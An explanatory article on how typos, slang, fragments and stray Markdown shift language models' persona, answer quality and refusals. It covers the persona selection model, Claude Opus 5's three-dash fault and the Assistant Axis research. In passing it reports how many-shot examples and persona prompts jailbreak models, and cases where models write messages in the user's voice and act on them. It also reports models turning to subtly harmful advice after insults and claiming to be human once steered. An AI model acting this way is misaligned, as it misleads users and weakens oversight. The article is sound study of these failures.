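# How unusual input styles change a language model's behaviour, persona and safety

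## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what counts as unusual input

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that write by predicting how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Their developers train them to answer as one character, usually a helpful and polite assistant, no matter who writes or how. This mostly works, but typing errors, slang, second-language grammar, an insult or a stray fragment of text can still change what a model writes, how accurate it is and whether it agrees to help. Researchers have measured these effects on benchmark questions, patients' messages and requests that a model might refuse. More than one explanation fits the results, and all start with how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

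### Predicting the next piece of text

Training begins with a very large collection of documents: books, news articles, code, web forums. The model receives the start of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If $x$ is the text so far and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of a continuation $y$, the whole continuation has the probability

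$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A model trained only this way is a base model. The formula does not favour true or helpful continuations over likely ones, and which continuations are likely depends on the kind of document $x$ seems to come from.

To predict text well, a base model has to continue the same question differently depending on where it appears. On a forum, someone asking why ice floats might write "ok dumb question but why does ice float, shouldnt solids sink". What follows is probably a stranger's reply, such as a joke, a decent explanation in lower case, or a complaint that people no longer search before posting. On an exam paper, the same question might read "4. Explain why ice floats on liquid water. (3 marks)", and what follows is quite likely question 5. If an answer does follow, it probably comes from a marking scheme and makes three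 separate points.

In an even simpler case from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model that receives "What's the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. In a small test for the same article, the writer gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, 143 words of a newer article by a colleague, and the model named the colleague as the author. The topic will have helped as well as the style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that infers these from the opening of a text can therefore predict the rest of it better.

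Base models also seem to keep more of the range of human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares machine-written texts with human ones along six dimensions of style, and the best overall performer was a base model, the plain text-completion version of Llama 3.1.

### From predictor to assistant

A base model will already act as a crude assistant if the document looks like a transcript. If the question about France has a user label before it and an assistant label after it, the most likely continuation becomes the answer. Researchers used to strengthen the effect with examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, mentions a 2021 prompt that opened with fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. These methods change only the document,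 so the model remains a pure predictor.

Post-training makes the character stick. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on chat sessions that people had written, and then hired 40 contractors to rank competing answers, as Understanding AI recounts. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then made answers of the preferred sort more likely. The result is an assistant persona, the character in which the model answers by default. (Training of this kind can also reduce output diversity, the degree to which a model's answers differ when the same prompt arrives many times.)

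When someone uses the finished product, software wraps the conversation in a chat template, a set of hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Almost all post-training uses this format, so the markers become a strong cue for the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model continued the words as though they were a line in a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, and filled in the rest of the file's technical details instead of writing a poem.

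The other fixed ingredient is the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. ChatGPT's first one began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". In January 2023 OpenAI changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT", which gave a sparsely described character a name. By the time a user's message arrives, the post-training, the template and the system prompt all point to the same persona, so one oddly spelt sentence is a small part of the evidence about which persona to adopt.

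### The persona selection model

That last way of putting it, with text as evidence about a character, comes from the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues set it out in February 2026 and claim no originality for the underlying idea, which others had discussed for years. During pre-training, they argue, a language model learns to simulate a great many characters: real people, fictional ones, robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example consists of an input $x$ and an approved answer $y$, and it works as evidence about who the Assistant is. For any candidate character $c$,

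$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c),$$

so characters who would plausibly have given that answer gain weight and the others lose it.

*The persona selection model* argues that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas rather than a single one, so "contextual information provided at runtime", including unusual input, can still shift which persona a user meets. The paper explains some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) in this way. If a prompt contains a long run of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, those examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

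In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for bird species, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Nothing in the training data mentioned states. But a person who uses those bird names is more likely than most to be living in that century, and the model appears to have shifted towards answering as that sort of person would.

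Their other main line of evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. When researchers trained GPT-4o on narrowly bad behaviour and it became malicious more generally, one internal pattern did most to control the change. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the training seems to have drawn on a character type that the model already had. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "impolite" were present after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding those early directions to the finished chat model's activations still pushed its answers towards the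 trait. The early directions were rough (their cosine similarity to the final ones started at about 0.3), and humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training builds the characters from nothing.

A commenter under *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong objected that most of the evidence could have supported the theory whichever way it came out. For example, training on insecure code makes models broadly malicious, which the theory explains by the kind of person who writes such code. Had the models stayed benign, one could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people with poor training, and counted that as support too. One of the post's authors replied that the code in question looks deliberately bad, and that what matters is the increase in malice over the original model. The commenter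 conceded that the bird result is harder to explain away. The complaint about hindsight still seems fair, and it is a reason to care about predictions made before the results are known.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty for the persona selection model. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, 100 of which featured a helper who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In ordinary chats afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The paper says these results "may conflict" with the persona selection model because, on a strict reading of that model, a story about a human helper is evidence about that helper and not about the Assistant. But the Assistant also took on more from characters who resemble it, such as helpful ones, which seems to be a reason to amend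 the persona selection model rather than reject it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less confident about whether post-training also gives the underlying model goals of its own, and whether the account will hold as post-training grows. One experiment shows why the first question is hard to settle. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near an even split. The Assistant's preferences had affected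 words that were supposed to be the user's. The persona may be leaking harmlessly into everything the model writes, or the preferences may no longer belong to the persona alone.

### Style as evidence about who should answer

The post does not work out what all this implies for spelling or slang, but the step is short. Split a prompt into the request $r$ and the style $s$ in which it arrives. The model's answer is then a mixture over the characters who might give it:

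$$P(y \mid r, s) = \sum_c P(c \mid r, s)\, P(y \mid r, s, c), \qquad P(c \mid r, s) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(s \mid r, c).$$

The last factor is how often this kind of character answers requests in this style in the training text. If sloppy questions tend to get answers from sloppy writers, a sloppy question makes the model more likely to answer as a sloppy writer would.

How much an unusual style raises the probability of a careless character depends on how firmly post-training has established the careful assistant. As an invented example, suppose a style appears 20 times as often before a careless character's answers as before the careful assistant's. If the odds initially favour the assistant by 999 to 1, the style raises the careless character's probability to about 2%. If they favour it by only 9 to 1, that probability rises to 69%. The theory is therefore compatible with both large and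 negligible effects, so the effect has to be measured in each model. The theory also allows for mild shifts among versions of the Assistant, such as style mirroring, in which a model's manner comes to resemble the user's.

This derivation has a weak link, because the style belongs to the person asking and the character to whoever answers, and the chat template exists to keep them apart. The effect should be strongest when a base model continues a text, since the prompt and the continuation often have the same writer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows the effect in Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, which was given three solved problems before each new one. When the solutions contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after correct solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Explicitly instructing it to write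 correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models did write more correct code overall, but they also got better at matching the quality of the code in the prompt.

Post-training appears to weaken this sensitivity without removing it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how a user's wording affects how readily models go along with a stated belief that contradicts what they learned in training. Base models were generally at least as easy to sway as their instruction-trained versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the instruction-trained version agreeing with the user's belief 18.1% more on average than the base model.

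The rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that odd input may simply be harder to read. A misspelt word reaches the model as a rarer string of tokens, some meaning gets lost, and performance drops as it would for a person reading bad handwriting. Or the input may be readable but so rare in training that the model never learned to handle it well. The Codex researchers considered this and thought it a small factor in their case, since public code is full of bugs like the ones they planted. The fact that the gap grows with model size also counts against it, because a larger model should cope better with difficult input.

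The two accounts make different predictions. If the model treats style as evidence about character, its answers should change in a particular direction. A casual prompt should bring a casual answer, and the model should still be able to do better on request. If the input is just hard to read, errors should increase with the amount of damage and show no consistent direction. Both can operate at once. Marks and colleagues themselves use something like the second account to explain why certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests. They attribute this to "bugs" that corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant. That is plausible, but the theory is harder to test if cases that don't fit it can be classed as bugs.

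### Kinds of unusual input

The table shows one request in five unusual forms. The plain version is "What is the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?"

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | Typos, spacing, stray capitals | "What is teh highest safe daily does of paracetamol for an adlut?" |
| Informal register | Slang, abbreviations, missing punctuation | "whats the most paracetamol u can have in a day lol" |
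| Non-native or dialect writing | Grammar and word choice | "For adult person, how much paracetamol in one day is still safe?" |
| Emotional tone | Courtesy, anger, fear | "I'm really scared, please, how much paracetamol a day is safe for an adult?" |
| Incomplete or document-like fragments | No full request, or no request at all | "paracetamol adult max daily" |

Typos and slang usually leave the request itself unchanged, so a different answer looks like a fault. Emotional tone is less clear-cut because it can carry information. A frightened person who asks about the maximum dose may already have taken too much, and a good pharmacist would respond to that. Even an insult can be informative. *Story Imprinting* reports that Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model, sometimes reversed its safe advice after an insult without any training on sabotage stories, apparently because it treated the insult as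 a rejection of the advice.

A fragment may contain no request, in which case the model has to infer what kind of document it is in. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, replied with many lines of Python. Programmers use that placeholder to mark where a user's text will go, often between the same speaker labels that Anthropic's chat format uses. The template that normally signals a conversation therefore looked like part of a script.

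"Unusual" here means unlike the tidy examples used to train and test models. Real users write less tidily than that, and increasingly so. The linguists Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Two language models helped label the prompts, and the linguists checked every label. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action ("translate", "summarise") fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of the drop comes from longer conversations, where "do the same for the rest" is enough, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

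Fragments and pasted text without instructions rose from 23.8% to 40.0% of indirect requests. That works out to a rise from about 8% to 17% of all prompts that asked for something. Politeness markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

The authors interpret this as users learning how much a model can infer from a fragment such as "to English". They acknowledge that their data cannot separate learning from a change in who uses ChatGPT, and people may share their odder conversations more readily than their routine ones. A preliminary sample from forums about prompt-writing showed the opposite trend, towards longer and more explicit prompts. Even so, bare fragments are becoming an ordinary way for the general public to talk to a chat model.

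### Persona, answer quality and refusals

An unusual prompt can affect a model's persona, the quality of its answers, and its refusals, but studies often measure only one of these. Persona is the character that seems to be answering. Researchers judge it from the text or from the model's activations, for instance along the Assistant Axis, an internal direction that tracks how assistant-like a model is being. Answer quality is the share of answers that are correct, or how sound the advice is. When refusals go wrong, the model may decline a harmless request, which is called a false refusal, or help with a harmful one that it would normally turn down.

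A change in one of these may not show up in the others. The helpers in the sabotage stories stayed friendly while their advice turned harmful, so a test that scored only their manner would not have detected the harm.

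## Three dashes sent to Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Simon Willison, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Three days later, users on X were sharing screenshots of a fault. When a message contained a divider of spaced dashes, the reply sometimes began mid-clause with a colon, as though Claude were finishing the user's sentence. One user guessed that the model had failed to detect the end of the user's turn.

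The simplest trigger was a message containing only three dashes. Such a message probably comes from an accidental key press or a program passing on an empty file, and a helpful assistant would say that it seems to be blank. Opus 5 sometimes did, but it also wrote essays, protocol specifications, transcripts of invented interviews and, once, a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol.

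Most of the measurements come from a personal blog post, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin’s Nerdy Things, 2026), which reports on 649 requests through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and another 720 made directly to Anthropic's API. The blogger had Claude run the tests and draft the analysis. GPT-5.6-sol, a model from OpenAI, reviewed the work, recalculated the statistics with its own code and rejected two of the findings. Claude's role in studying itself is less of a concern because the central results are counts and lengths rather than its opinions, and the blogger published the raw replies. Results that depend on judgement, such as what counts as a "document", deserve more caution.

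### Which inputs set it off

An early test compared fifteen short inputs over 72 requests, with no system prompt.

| Input | Mean length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `----------` | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and a vertical bar | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

These averages are rough. Seventy-two requests over fifteen inputs is about five each, and replies to ten identical requests containing only three dashes ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. A single reply of 4,867 tokens adds almost 1,000 tokens to an average of five replies. So the order of the top three rows means little, and the figure for three asterisks is hard to tell apart from the highest figure in the group that supposedly had no effect. The gap between three dashes and two is more believable, because three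 dashes again produced documents more often than not in later runs on Anthropic's interface.

The blogger attributes the behaviour to Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which three or more dashes draw a horizontal line and hash signs begin a heading. Two dashes do neither, and Opus 5 correctly replied that the message looked empty. `<hr>`, the HTML code for the same horizontal line, did not trigger the behaviour either, though it should have if the idea of a divider were enough. The blogger concludes that valid Markdown with no document around it makes the model treat the message as an unfinished document.

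That rule doesn't fit every case. A lone `>` or `1.` is also valid Markdown (an empty quotation and an empty list item), but neither had any effect. `===` apparently had an effect, although it has no special meaning in standard Markdown when it stands alone. The effective marks may simply be the ones people type in plain-text files just before writing more. A row of dashes also opens the block of settings at the top of many web pages' source files, where `<hr>` would almost never appear. This would suggest that the model is going by how files usually start, but nobody has tested the idea.

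### Finishing the user's text

Some replies began partway through a word or clause. One opened with "'d like you to write", which needs an "I" in front of it. The blogger considered whether pieces of the chat template were leaking into the reply or the model was continuing from the user's last character.

To decide between these explanations, the blogger sent only the beginning of a settings block, a line of dashes followed by "layout: post". Replies began with "_id", "_title" and "_categories". Joined to the user's last word, these make "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories", which are plausible names for further settings. The text of a fixed template would not depend on the user's last word, so these openings cannot be leaked pieces of one.

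The test rules out the template as the source of the words. But the template also marks where the user's turn ends, and it could still have failed to do that. A model that missed the marker would continue the user's text, as Opus 5 did. In a LessWrong thread from that spring about an earlier Claude fault, a commenter had similarly proposed that broken markers left the model acting as if it were inside the user's turn.

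Another of the blog's tests makes a plain missing marker unlikely. The blogger cut ordinary prose off in mid-word ("The quick brown fo"), and in all 12 attempts Opus 5 replied that the message looked incomplete. When the cut came inside a settings block, at "title: The Carto", the model went on with the file, in one case by adding ": The Cartographer's Confession". The marker was presumably in place both times. It seems to be enough for ordinary prose, but a convincing half-written file can outweigh it. (This suits the persona selection model, which treats the prompt as evidence.)

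Opus 5 also made the opposite mistake twice in the data, when it broke off partway through a reply and began reasoning about what it had just written as if a user had sent it. In one of these replies, it had invented a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I", and the model worked out what this person had probably meant to ask and gave good advice about the dough. Stray internal markers appeared in about 1% of replies.

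Earlier Claude models had made related mistakes. Edward James Young reported on LessWrong in spring 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while monitoring training runs alone, sometimes wrote itself a message labelled "Human" and then acted on it. Another user in the thread saw Opus 4.6 ask whether to save its changes and then answer "Yes, please commit" on the user's behalf.

Dwyer (2026) collected more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* and at first blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's internal notes as the user's words. Readers then reported similar mix-ups in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's, and Dwyer noted that they seemed to happen when a conversation was near the model's length limit. A bug in one company's software would not explain all of these reports. Whether these cases and the three-dash replies share a cause is unknown, but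 in both the model loses track of whose turn it is.

### What stopped it

With no system prompt, Opus 5 responded to three dashes with a document in 7 to 10 out of 12 requests on Anthropic's interface. The blogger then added a one-line system prompt, similar to those in commercial products, telling the model that it was Claude, an AI assistant, chatting with a user through a messaging interface. In 24 requests with this prompt, Opus 5 wrote no documents and asked for clarification every time. A true rate of up to about 12% could still produce that result, but the drop is clear.

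A shorter system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", barely helped. With reasoning (text the model writes for itself before it answers) switched off, the model still wrote documents in response to 9 of 12 requests. The blogger thinks the prompt has to mention a user and a conversation, because otherwise it makes no sense to think of a message as blank. That seems right to me, based on the numbers, since describing the situation helped much more than naming the character.

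Reasoning by itself did no better, with documents in 10 of 12 requests. Combining reasoning with the "helpful assistant" prompt reduced the count to 1 of 12, a difference that chance alone would produce only about three times in a thousand. Perhaps reasoning lets the model check whether the message is blank, and the short prompt gives it just enough reason to do so. An earlier run on Bedrock had suggested that reasoning at maximum effort was enough to prevent the documents by itself (209 tokens on average, against 2,794 with reasoning off), but it had only four requests in each group.

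Opus 5 sometimes kept writing after it had reached the right answer. In one run with reasoning switched off, it reasoned in its visible output anyway. Within the first 1,500 characters it had decided to ask for clarification and drafted a good two-sentence message. It then repeatedly announced that it was finished, writing "Done." alone on a line 27 times, and delivered the same two sentences about 4,000 characters later.

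Reports from the following days suggest that ordinary chatbots are affected too, although the blogger reassures readers that they are fine because nearly all have a system prompt. On 29 July another X user, Matt Henderson, publicised a different trigger, the words "see the below" followed by a long dash. It worked in Claude's own app, which has a system prompt. In the LessWrong thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one contributor got text of this kind about 70% of the time with reasoning set to low or medium. Another used OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, and found that it worked almost every time with the default system prompt and reasoning off.

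A line about messaging stops three bare dashes from working as a trigger, but it may not stop a message that refers to text it doesn't include, such as "See the below". That phrase sounds like a user talking, whereas dashes could belong to any file. The missing text would naturally be something the user had pasted in, which may be why this trigger so often produced invented user messages.

### Base model or imitation of users

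The fullest record of Claude's replies to the three dashes is *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), an essay by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology who studies how chatbots can reinforce delusions. Nicholls generated several hundred replies. In the first, Claude sensibly answered that nothing had arrived. The second was an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father, an encyclopaedia editor. Later replies included a request to make a story about a duck "more mature and dark", a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never run, and dialogues between a "Human" and an "Assistant".

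Nicholls and the person who started the LessWrong thread both thought that Claude was behaving much more like a base model than an assistant. Replies began mid-sentence, changed speaker or language without warning, and could be any length. Old techniques for steering base models also worked again. For example, "see the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one. When users asked Claude why it had written a reply, it insisted that they had written it.

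The vocabulary is evidence for the opposite view, because the invented users talk like Claude. Both Nicholls and the thread's author noticed that they say "genuinely" and "load-bearing" and often use long dashes. A base model trained on millions of real forum posts should imitate users better than this. One contributor to the thread disagreed and found the text more human than Claude's usual style, and nobody has counted the words. Still, the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is a precedent for the Assistant's traits appearing in a user's words.

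The subject matter of the invented conversations is harder to interpret. Many concerned delusions, self-harm or attempts to talk Claude out of its rules. One contributor suggested that the model was drawing on a stage of post-training devoted to safety, in which such conversations would be common. The thread's author replied that people share the shocking outputs and leave out mundane ones such as recipes, but agreed that safety themes seemed more common than usual. Almost all of the contributor's own outputs were about safety, but nearly all of them came from the wording "see the transcript below", which may have skewed them.

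The replies Nicholls received are harder to interpret because the Claude app can save summaries of past conversations and place them before each new message. Nicholls's past conversations were largely about AI and delusion, and Claude wrote about a researcher called Luke who was losing touch with reality. It got the biographical facts roughly right but the writing style wrong, as one would expect of a model that had only summaries to work from. This doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because a base model would also use whatever the prompt contained.

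The cartographers are better evidence, since the blogger's requests contained no saved memory. Out of 160 early replies, 14 had "cartograph" in the first line. Several stories shared the title "The Cartographer's Confession" but had different text, and Nicholls separately received "The Cartographer's Daughter". When the blogger sent the unfinished title "The Cartographer of", the model completed it with something absent or unmade in 10 of 12 attempts. It did the same in 15 of 24 attempts for "The Archivist of" and in 0 of 24 for "The Cobbler of", where it used place names instead.

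The blogger argues that the pattern depends on whether the person in the title makes representations or objects. This may be right, but enlarging the less certain groups after seeing the first results makes the significance tests look stronger than they are. More importantly, mapmakers are far less common in human writing than in these responses. A base model continuing from three dashes should produce blog posts, manuals and email signatures. Later training seems to have added or at least amplified the preference for cartographers, unless the base model learned it from AI-written stories on the web.

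Other models also tend to write about particular subjects when a prompt has almost no content. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave sixteen models prompts with no topic, some of them only punctuation, and concluded that the results reflect the models' underlying tendencies. This makes Opus 5's recurring subjects less remarkable but doesn't explain where they come from.

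A model can also write a user's message without reverting to its base state. *Magpie* (2024) gives an assistant model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model writes the message, and a second step collects the answer. Models trained on no more than 400,000 of these examples did better overall than official versions trained on over 10 million, though they showed some weakness on reasoning tasks. Assistant-trained models evidently have a usable knowledge of what users ask.

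On balance, the imitation account fits better. Opus 5 was continuing a text, as base models do, but with the vocabulary and themes of a trained assistant. All ten replies in the test of identical requests also ended with the normal end-of-turn signal, as chat models' replies usually do. The obvious way to settle the question would be to send three dashes to Opus 5's base model and count how often cartographers appear in the replies. Only Anthropic can do that, because it does not release its base models.

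Some users suspected that Claude was showing them other people's private messages. Nicholls could not disprove this but thought it extremely unlikely, because the invented users sounded so much like Claude and so many details came from Nicholls's own life. In a similar earlier case, a post on the blog noperator.dev described what looked like strangers' requests, including one about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney, in the titles that Claude's research feature displayed. Anthropic replied that they were example queries its staff had written into the system prompt.

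### Blocked replies and the dispute over safeguards

Anthropic's interface cut the reply short with a refusal in 10.7% of the 720 requests sent through it. Almost all of these refusals came from unfinished documents, and some were hard to explain. The heading "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in 12 out of 12 requests. Removing the number or changing "Cartographer" to "Blacksmith" eliminated the refusals. Changing "Maintenance" to "Survey" reduced them to 1 in 12, and ending the heading after "Maintenance Log 447:" reduced them to 4.

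The blogger had no explanation and asked readers for theories. Anthropic's records showed 45 to 70 output tokens for replies that arrived almost empty, so the model had started writing before something stopped it. A separate filter may have flagged the continuation, causing the interface to withhold it. Since the headings are harmless, these look like false refusals. But 10.7% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the blogger was deliberately sending strange fragments.

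The blogger concluded from two replies that the fault did not switch off Claude's safety training. In one, Opus 5 spontaneously wrote a long dialogue arguing that a model does not become free by losing its constraints. In the other, it denied having the rebellious hidden self that the blogger tried to assign it.

Nicholls, who had read far more of the output, disagreed. When Claude appeared as itself in these texts, it never gave in to a harmful request. But the model also wrote distressing scenes, some of them about Nicholls, that the assistant persona would normally keep out of a conversation. In many of the worst replies, the model ended by disowning what it had written, for instance by presenting it as a passage from someone's novel.

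Part of this disagreement is about the purpose of a safeguard, which can be to refuse dangerous requests or to spare users disturbing material they didn't ask for. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 "cooperates with misuse less than any other model we tested", but that concerns dangerous requests and has little bearing on a blank message. One contributor to the LessWrong thread claimed that the fault could get Claude to break its rules, but no one has published a systematic test with harmful requests. Nicholls's record is enough to show a real failure to spare users disturbing material, and saved memory made it worse by making the scenes personal.

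### Uneven reproduction and an apparent fix

Nicholls found the effect mostly in Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although one LessWrong contributor also produced it with Fable, another Claude model. The blog's tests covered only Opus 5, so its figures may not apply to other versions of Claude or to other companies' models.

Even within the Claude app, results differed from person to person. The contributor who succeeded with Fable had failed more than 30 times in the app before switching to the API. Another compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not show the effect, probably because Anthropic's servers handled them differently. Many people could not reproduce it with saved memory on, but Nicholls could and never found out why.

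From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5, and contributors to the thread reported that it had stopped working in the app. It remained easier to trigger in Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, and may not have needed to retrain the model to do so, since one line of system prompt had made so much difference to the three-dash version. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote, and it does not appear to have published an explanation since.

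## Measuring how far a model has moved from its assistant persona

People argued over whether Opus 5's replies to three dashes showed that it had stopped acting as an assistant, partly because outsiders could see only its text. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also record the model's activations during a conversation and compare them with its activations in its usual role. This lets them measure persona drift, a model's movement away from the assistant persona during a conversation. So far researchers have used this method to study roles, topics and emotional talk, but hardly at all to study spelling or slang.

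### Early evidence from answers alone

In early 2023, researchers mostly had to infer a change of persona from what a model wrote about itself and its values. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, whether it supported being unplugged, and it chose yes. They then had it write a first-person poem, which turned out to be about fear and facing the darkness. When they repeated the question, it chose no.

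The full experiment placed each of sixteen short pieces of writing (poems, stories, satires and opinion pieces) before questions on nine subjects and tested five related models. One subject was deontology, the view that an act is right because it follows a duty, not because of its consequences. After a story, GPT-3.5 agreed with deontological statements more often, while an older related model agreed with them less often. In many cases the average answer barely changed, although individual answers could change a lot.

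The experimenters suspected that the model was simulating a different character after each piece of writing. Its answers alone can't establish this, because a poem that expresses fear makes fearful words more likely to come next, whichever character the model is simulating.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona in the activations of three open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They had each model play many characters to see where its default persona fell among them.

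With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers wrote 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each role. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to bring out differences in character, for example by asking about people who take credit for others' work. Another language model then judged how fully each answer was in role, since a model told to be a ghost may simply explain that it is an AI.

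For each token a model writes, every layer of its network produces a list of several thousand numbers. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the lists from a middle layer over all the tokens of the answers that were in role. The resulting list, called a role vector, represents the model playing that role, such as a ghost. Every role faced the same questions, so comparing two role vectors should cancel out most of the subject matter. They also recorded the default assistant on the same questions, either with neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or with none.

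The axis is the difference between two averages. If $\bar{a}$ is the average activation of the default assistant and $r_1, \dots, r_R$ are the vectors of the fully played roles, then

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i .$$

This gives a direction that points from the average character towards the assistant.

A direction can be computed from any two averages, so the formula alone doesn't show that this one is important. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis, in which Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the role vectors alone. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was not used to find this direction, but it fell only 3% of the way in from the end. It was far from both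 ends on each of the next nine directions. The main direction also resembles $v$, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one).

To place a new answer on the axis, one rescales $v$ to length 1 and computes the projection of the activations $h$ onto it:

$$\langle h, v \rangle = \sum_j h_j v_j .$$

Suppose a toy model's activations contain two numbers instead of thousands, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 0)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. The higher the projection, the more the activations resemble those of the default assistant rather than those of the average role-played character. The number is only useful for comparing answers from the same model at the same layer.

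A low projection doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. Even all the persona directions together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects content and grammar.

### Pushing a model along the axis

If the axis controls behaviour, moving a model along it should change what the model writes. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations at every token while the model writes.

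The researchers steered the models away from the assistant end in conversations where the system prompt assigned an assistant-like job, such as lawyer or debugger. Without steering, the models usually accepted the job but still identified themselves as AI. As a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering, but after steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. As an economist, the steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred names suited to software, while Llama claimed to be human about as often as it used software-like names.

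When the researchers steered harder, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical, theatrical style. Qwen's debugger became "C-17", who prayed "to the god of the code". Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that this may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". That is plausible, since the far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, many of them more dramatic than a consultant. But strong steering also pushes the activations to values the model would rarely reach by itself, so the mystical style is poor evidence about where an ordinary conversation might lead.

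Steering the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced how often jailbreaks produced harmful answers. The test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each combining a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. With steering, outright refusals rose only slightly, because the models mostly gave harmless advice on the topic instead.

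A similar axis exists in base models. Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model the role-playing answers that the chat version had written, repeated the analysis and found nearly identical main directions. This alone shows only that the base model distinguishes the same characters in text it is given. So they also used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the completions had more speakers who were therapists and consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. The axis seems to begin as a direction for helpful human professionals, as the persona selection model would predict, and to become associated with AI during post-training.

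### Conversations that move a model

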